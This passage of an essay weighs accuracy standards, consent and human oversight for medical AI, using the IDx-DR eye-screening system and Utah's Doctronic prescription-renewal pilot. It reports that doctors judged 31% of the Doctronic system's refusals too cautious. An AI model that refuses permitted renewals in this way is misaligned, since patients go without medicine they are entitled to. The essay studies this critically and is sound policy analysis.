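Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which eye specialists who looked directly into patients' eyes had average sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% by the same grading standard. At those rates, specialists would miss between 64 and 159 of the 238 patients, while a system that just met the 85% minimum would miss 36. If the harm is a missed case, the minimum was a stricter bar, with a harm weight of about 1.8 against the best group of specialists and 4.5 against the worst. The comparison is rough because the specialists examined different patients, and the sensitivity figures don't count their false alarms.

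The trial also leaves some doubt about whether IDx-DR meets the minimum, since the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%. A regulator who judged it by the lower end of that interval would have asked for a larger trial.

Newer systems include EyeArt, which detected 95.7% of cases that needed referral in 30,405 English screening episodes, according to *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints*. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a successor to IDx-DR that uses a cheaper handheld camera and needs only one photograph of each eye. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, August 2026) reports three trials of another system, AEYE-DS, with more than 1,200 patients. A clinic that can choose between several systems should compare them with one another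 as well as with specialists.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah lets companies test AI products under temporary exemptions from state rules. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows Doctronic's AI system to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a clinician has already prescribed the drug and it is on a list of about 190. The system may not start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled substances.

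The patient first proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or an old label. The system checks the prescription against a pharmacy database. She then answers questions about side effects, other medicines, allergies and changes in her health. If her answers conflict or raise safety concerns, the case goes to a doctor. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

Under the agreement, human review becomes lighter in three phases:

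- For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before the pharmacy receives it.
- For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews every decision afterwards.
- From then on, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

This is a small number of patients for detecting rare harms. By the 3/*n* rule, if doctors found no dangerous renewals among the first 250 patients, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2%. If they found none among 1,250, it could be as high as 0.24%. The agreement lists rates for Doctronic to report, such as how often doctors agree with the system, but sets no minimum score for any of them, whereas IDx-DR had to beat figures fixed in advance.

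Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. The system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second doctor reviewed cases where the first wanted more information, and at least one doctor approved 97% of the recommendations. Doctors also thought that 31% of the system's refusals were too cautious. For every 1,000 requests, the system recommended about 22 renewals that neither doctor approved and made about 87 refusals that doctors thought were too cautious.

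The 97% figure is biased upward because a second doctor looked only at cases where the first had disagreed with the system, so the second opinion could raise the score but not lower it. The doctors also worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. Agreement with doctors does not prove the system is right, since both can make the same mistake. The company's application cites a study in which its treatment plans matched clinicians' in 99.2% of 500 cases, but those were urgent-care visits, not renewals.

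About three months after the pilot launched in January 2026, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reported in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that the state knew of no serious safety incidents and had no robust evidence of benefits yet. In August the pilot was still in its first phase, and the state had begun an independent review. According to Fierce Healthcare, 10% of cases would be checked in the second phase, which would be much weaker than the full review in the agreement.

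Utah went further in October, when it approved a Nolla Health system that writes initial prescriptions for acne. Doctors review the prescriptions in three stages, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The system was one of three new pilots that could eventually work without human review, according to Vaidya (2026) in *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*.

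### What patients can consent to

A surgeon may cut a patient open if the patient consents. If the constraint against doing harm protects people's authority over their own bodies, as Woollard argues, then people can waive that protection. So when a patient understands and accepts the risk that an AI will wrongly renew a prescription, the main moral reason for counting that harm more heavily no longer applies. Pedestrians, by contrast, never had the chance to accept or refuse the risk from a self-driving fleet.

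But consent requires information. Under the agreement, Doctronic must tell patients that they are dealing with AI, how it will use their data and where to complain, but it need not tell them how often the system or doctors make mistakes. Without these figures, a patient who agrees to use the system cannot judge whether it is a good choice for her.

Some patients may be unable to judge even when they have the figures. The drug list includes donepezil and memantine, which doctors prescribe for dementia. People who take them may need a relative to decide for them, and the relative may choose partly for convenience.

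A patient with no doctor may also accept almost any terms. Doctronic's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewals. When patients have few options, the state has a reason to set minimum terms, even though their consent can still be valid, as it is for emergency surgery.

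### When the alternative is no care

A specialist's accuracy is a misleading benchmark for IDx-DR when many patients never see a specialist. If half of the 238 people with the disease had eye exams and specialists detected 73% of those cases, they would find 87. IDx-DR would flag 208 if all 238 took the test during an ordinary visit to the doctor. Flagged patients still have to see a specialist, but the system would lead to more diagnoses if specialists saw and confirmed the disease in more than 42% of those 208.

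Easier access seems to lead more people to get screened. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes ACCESS, a randomised trial in which AI screening raised the completion rate among young people with diabetes to 100%.

Specialists detect 73% of cases but examine only half of the people who have the disease, so by this reasoning a system with a sensitivity of only 36.5% would find as many cases if it tested everyone. It would be a much worse test for the half who already have exams, because it would find half as many of their cases. The benchmark depends on what care each patient would otherwise get, and an average can hide a large loss to some patients.

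The same problem arises with prescriptions. Suppose that in a year the AI system would seriously harm 8 of every 1,000 patients who use it, doctors would harm 5, and going without the medicine would harm 40. If a share *p* of the users would otherwise have seen a doctor, the system reduces total harm when

8 < 5p + 40(1 − p)

The system could be worse than a doctor and still do good overall, as long as the share of its users who gave up a doctor to use it (*p*) is below about 91%. Those users would each face more risk than before.

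Patients usually know whether they have a doctor, so if Doctronic published honest figures on its risks, many of them could decide for themselves whether to use it. People without a doctor would have good reason to use the system, but those with one would have good reason not to, unless they valued the convenience more than the small extra risk.

The Utah office cites an estimate that 22.1% of the state's adults have no primary care provider. It also cites research linking 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medicine as prescribed. Renewals could prevent only some of these deaths. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from difficulty getting prescriptions, but he included people who cannot afford the drugs. Faster renewals don't help them.

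Comparing the AI with no care is fair only while these patients really can't get care. If a state could give them a nurse at reasonable cost, approving a mediocre AI because it is better than no care would leave them worse off than they need to be. That is a reason to review the permit as services change, but refusing it now would leave people who need blood pressure tablets this month waiting for a clinic that the state may never build.

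### Missed diagnoses and wrong prescriptions

When IDx-DR misses a case, the disease destroys the patient's sight, so the software seems to have allowed harm rather than done it. When an AI system renews a drug that has begun to damage a patient's kidneys, it seems to do harm, because the drug it prescribed causes the damage. Someone who thinks doing harm is worse than allowing it might therefore want a stricter bar for AI that prescribes than for AI that diagnoses.

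This would often be bad for the patient. Let *p* now be the chance that a drug has become unsafe for her, *H* the harm it would then do, and *B* the benefit of continuing it if it is safe. With a harm weight of *w*, the system should renew when

w × p × H < (1 − p) × B

Suppose *H* is ten times *B*. With a weight of 1, the system should renew if the chance of harm is below about 9%. With a weight of 2, the limit falls to about 5%. A patient with a 7% chance of harm would be better off with the drug, but a system using the higher weight would refuse to renew it. She bears both the risk of taking the drug and the risk of going without it, just as a child bears the risks of both flu and a vaccine reaction, so the extra weight protects nobody else.

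The two errors can still deserve different limits because their consequences differ. An unnecessary referral from IDx-DR leads to an unneeded appointment, while a missed case can lead to loss of sight. Doctronic's refusals do relatively little harm if a doctor sees the patient soon afterwards, because *B* is then only the benefit of avoiding a short delay. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. The case for doing so depends on how long refused patients have to wait.

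The distinction becomes harder to apply when a patient relied on the system. Suppose a woman who sees an eye specialist every year is offered IDx-DR at her family doctor's office. The system clears her, so she cancels her appointment, but she has the disease and loses some of her sight. The all-clear did more than fail to help, because it led her to give up protection that somebody else was ready to provide. This is close to removing the firefighter's net in McMahan's example. If she had never planned to see a specialist, the same result would merely have left her as she was.

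A stricter bar for doing harm would then have to vary with each patient's plans, which the software doesn't know. It would also be a poor way to judge what matters to her, which is whether switching from a specialist to the software put her at more risk. If her specialist would have found 73% of cases, her chance of being missed fell from 27% to 12.8%, and she was unlucky. If her specialist would have found 95%, it rose from 5% to 12.8%, and she has a serious complaint unless someone warned her. For a patient who gives up a doctor, the fair minimum is the care that doctor would have provided, whichever kind of error is involved.

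One decision can also contain both errors, prescribing the wrong drug and missing a problem. Chlorthalidone, a blood pressure drug on Doctronic's list, can upset the balance of salts in the blood, so a doctor might order a blood test before renewing it. If the AI system renews it without a test for a patient whose salts are out of balance, it makes both errors, and separate bars for each would conflict.

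In May, the Utah office proposed to address this with different rules for different drugs. Patients on chlorthalidone would need a blood test on file within 30 days of their first refill and a doctor's visit at day 90. The system would ask people on blood thinners about bleeding and send any worrying answer to a doctor. Flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, would come off the list. These rules suit patients whom a doctor would otherwise have monitored, but some people without a doctor will fail to get the test and lose their medicine.

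### Whether AI should have to do better than clinicians

In April the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot, arguing that renewals require "reassessment and clinical decision-making" (quoted in TechTarget). The American College of Physicians said a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient is getting worse. It is concerned about any plan to let AI approve renewals without a doctor who reviews them at the time and is accountable for them.

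That is a stricter rule than doctors follow, who can renew a prescription without a second doctor checking. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania and other experts ask for something closer to parity. *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reports that they don't oppose AI prescribing but want it to meet rigorous standards like those for doctors, who go through years of training and tests before they get a licence.

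The Utah office argues against a stricter bar in its memorandum. Critics wanted Doctronic to obtain each patient's full medical records before renewing a prescription. The office answered that this would impose "a standard not currently met by several conventional channels". Busy clinics often approve refills in batches with little individual review, telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients whose records they cannot see, and pharmacists in most states can extend some prescriptions using only dispensing records.

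The office also describes the weakness in this comparison. An emergency doctor without records can still examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know her. Old test results also matter most in long-term illness, the kind Doctronic handles. As a compromise, the office requires Doctronic to encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and to record why anyone declines.

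The compromise is reasonable for patients who have no records to share. For patients who do, carelessness by other providers is a weak excuse for not checking the records. If fetching a record takes a few seconds and would reveal a dangerous change, Doctronic should fetch it when the patient agrees, even if a tired doctor would not have looked.

The AI system was at first held to a lower standard of accountability than clinicians. Patients can sue a careless doctor for malpractice, but Doctronic tried to rule out such lawsuits in its terms, although its agreement with the state preserves patients' legal remedies. The maker of IDx-DR accepts liability by contract in place of the clinicians who use it, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. Requiring Doctronic to do the same would only hold it to the standard that already applies to doctors.

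Radpour (2026), in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, objects to judging AI by any fixed accuracy score. Radpour writes about laboratory safety but draws on medical studies, including one in which AI support cut diagnostic errors from 22% to 12%. If a person spots 80% of hazards, an AI system spots 70%, and their mistakes are unrelated, both miss a hazard only 6% of the time (0.2 × 0.3). The pair is therefore much safer than the person alone, even though the AI system is worse than the person at spotting hazards.

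This is a good argument for letting a mediocre system assist a doctor, but it counts against removing the doctor. If Doctronic's system wrongly approved 3% of requests and a reviewing doctor caught 80% of those errors, the review would cut the wrong approvals reaching the pharmacy from 3% of requests to 0.6%. The real reduction is probably smaller, because the reviewing doctor may grow complacent, as Rafaela Vasquez did in Tempe.

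A doctor's review also matters more for some drugs than for others. Doctronic's list runs from vitamin D and hay fever tablets to blood thinners, and under the agreement all of them move to lighter review after the same number of patients. Utah could instead drop the doctor's check for vitamin D long before dropping it for blood thinners, which can cause fatal bleeding.
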